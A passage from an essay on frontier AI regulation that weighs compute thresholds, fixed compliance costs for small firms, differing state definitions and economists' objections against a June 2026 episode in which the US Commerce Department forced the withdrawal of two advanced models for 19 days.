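### What a low threshold costs small companies

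In October 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected to the low threshold in a draft federal bill written by Anthropic, which would treat models above 10^25 operations as frontier models. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his warning that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He said the cutoff was about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 operations used for leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

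Kaplan's disclosure weakens the comparison, because most of Anthropic's recent models were within a factor of ten of the proposed threshold or below it. But Sacks has a point about price. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10^25 operations would take about 7 million chip-hours and cost about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. Running 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million.

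Many compliance costs are fixed, so they take up a larger share of a small company's revenue. If a safety framework, tests and legal advice cost $2 million a year (an invented figure), that is 0.4 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 20 per cent for one that earns $10 million. SB 53 therefore applies its heavier duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, but this also exempts a small company with a dangerous model from most of them.

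Costs also rise when states use different definitions. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* notes that a Michigan bill would cover anyone who spent $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, regardless of computing power. If five or ten more states write their own definitions, developers will need lawyers to work out which rules apply to which model. The foundation, which generally opposes regulation, would prefer states to share one definition and thinks SB 53 might provide it.

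### The economist's objection

In a 2024 essay subtitled *Just Relax*, the economist John Cochrane argues that people have almost never foreseen the social effects of a new technology, so rules written in advance will address the wrong problems. He says societies usually deal with harms as they appear. Like LeCun, he expects regulatory capture.

There is good evidence from privacy law that rules can reduce competition. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the EU's data protection rules took effect in 2018, and that the number of new ones fell by half. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), found that websites used 15 per cent fewer outside companies to handle advertising and measurement for European visitors, and that the market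 for these services became 17 per cent more concentrated, to Google's benefit.

These effects are large, but privacy rules apply to practically every business with customers, including a two-person company with one app. SB 53 reaches perhaps a dozen developers. Some of the vanished apps may also have been misusing personal data, in which case the rules worked as intended. The studies show that rules which make no allowance for size can hurt small firms badly. A law with a high revenue threshold should hurt them much less, though it may discourage companies from growing past the threshold.

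Waiting for harm and letting victims sue can also deter innovation, because companies don't know who will have to pay. Gans cites a study by Galasso and Luo (2022), which found that patents on medical implants fell by 35 percent after a possible extension of product liability. A company may even find it easier to plan for required tests than for what a jury might decide in ten years.

Nobody has comparable measurements for frontier regulation. SB 53 has applied for only eleven months, and in that time the leading companies have released new models every few months, so it hasn't stopped them from doing so. But the law might still have slowed some research or discouraged a start-up that nobody will ever hear of.

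Cochrane also worries that early rules will be wrong and hard to get rid of. Ziosi and colleagues, who support SB 53, share some of this worry but see the law as a way to gather evidence for better rules (*Trust but Verify*, 2026). So far California has found it easy to reopen the subject. In August 2026 OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September Newsom ordered new safety plans that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

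The resulting recommendations go much further than SB 53. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they include mandatory independent testing at every stage of a model's life and powers to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to cap the use of AI that designs its own successors.

Every proposed change makes the rules stricter, and Casper and colleagues concede that light rules may be a first step towards heavy ones. But the incidents of 2026 prompted these changes, and a state that had passed nothing in 2025 would probably have wanted to act too. If California's incident reports are reassuring for several years, we will see whether the state can also loosen rules that prove too strict. The biologists at the NIH loosened theirs within three years, though these were guidelines that no legislature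 had to repeal.

### Nineteen days in June

A government without suitable rules may still act when it becomes alarmed. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which returned on 1 July. An executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework and disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's account of the episode, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), concludes that the government had in practice created a licence.

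Export controls exist to keep sensitive goods from foreigners, and officials used them because they were available. Congress had never set a threshold for dangerous models, a test for whether a model crossed it, or a list of safeguards that would satisfy the government. Customers lost access to the models for 19 days, and other companies learned that the same could happen to them, but not what would trigger it.

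At the VivaTech fair that month, LeCun attacked the decision. "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no," he said, according to Kitson. He saw the ban as a tool of American power, though he expected its effect to be limited. He also argued that the companies' closed models were a basic flaw, and praised Chinese developers for publishing theirs.

He is right that this was a heavy measure with little public justification. But it is a poor argument for postponing frontier regulation, because a government that has postponed it is left with roughly this kind of measure. Officials with the power to require tests, closer monitoring or restricted access for particular customers could have tried those before withdrawal. The Comet's operator had no such choice in 1954. The only safe response to an unexplained crash was to stop flying, and the operator resumed flights too soon.

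The episode doesn't prove that early legislation would have gone better. A frontier law wouldn't have taken away the Commerce Department's export powers, and an administration in a hurry might have used them anyway. California's SB 53 was already in force and made no difference. The order was also quick to reverse, as few statutes are. Nobody has published an estimate of what it cost Anthropic's customers or shown that it prevented any harm.

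In June 2026 the US government waited until it was alarmed and then issued an order under a law written for another purpose. That changes the comparison Cochrane and LeCun invite, between an early rule with all its likely errors and a government that waits calmly for better evidence. The costs of an early rule have to be weighed partly against the costs of orders like that one, which affect large and small companies alike and give them no time to prepare.
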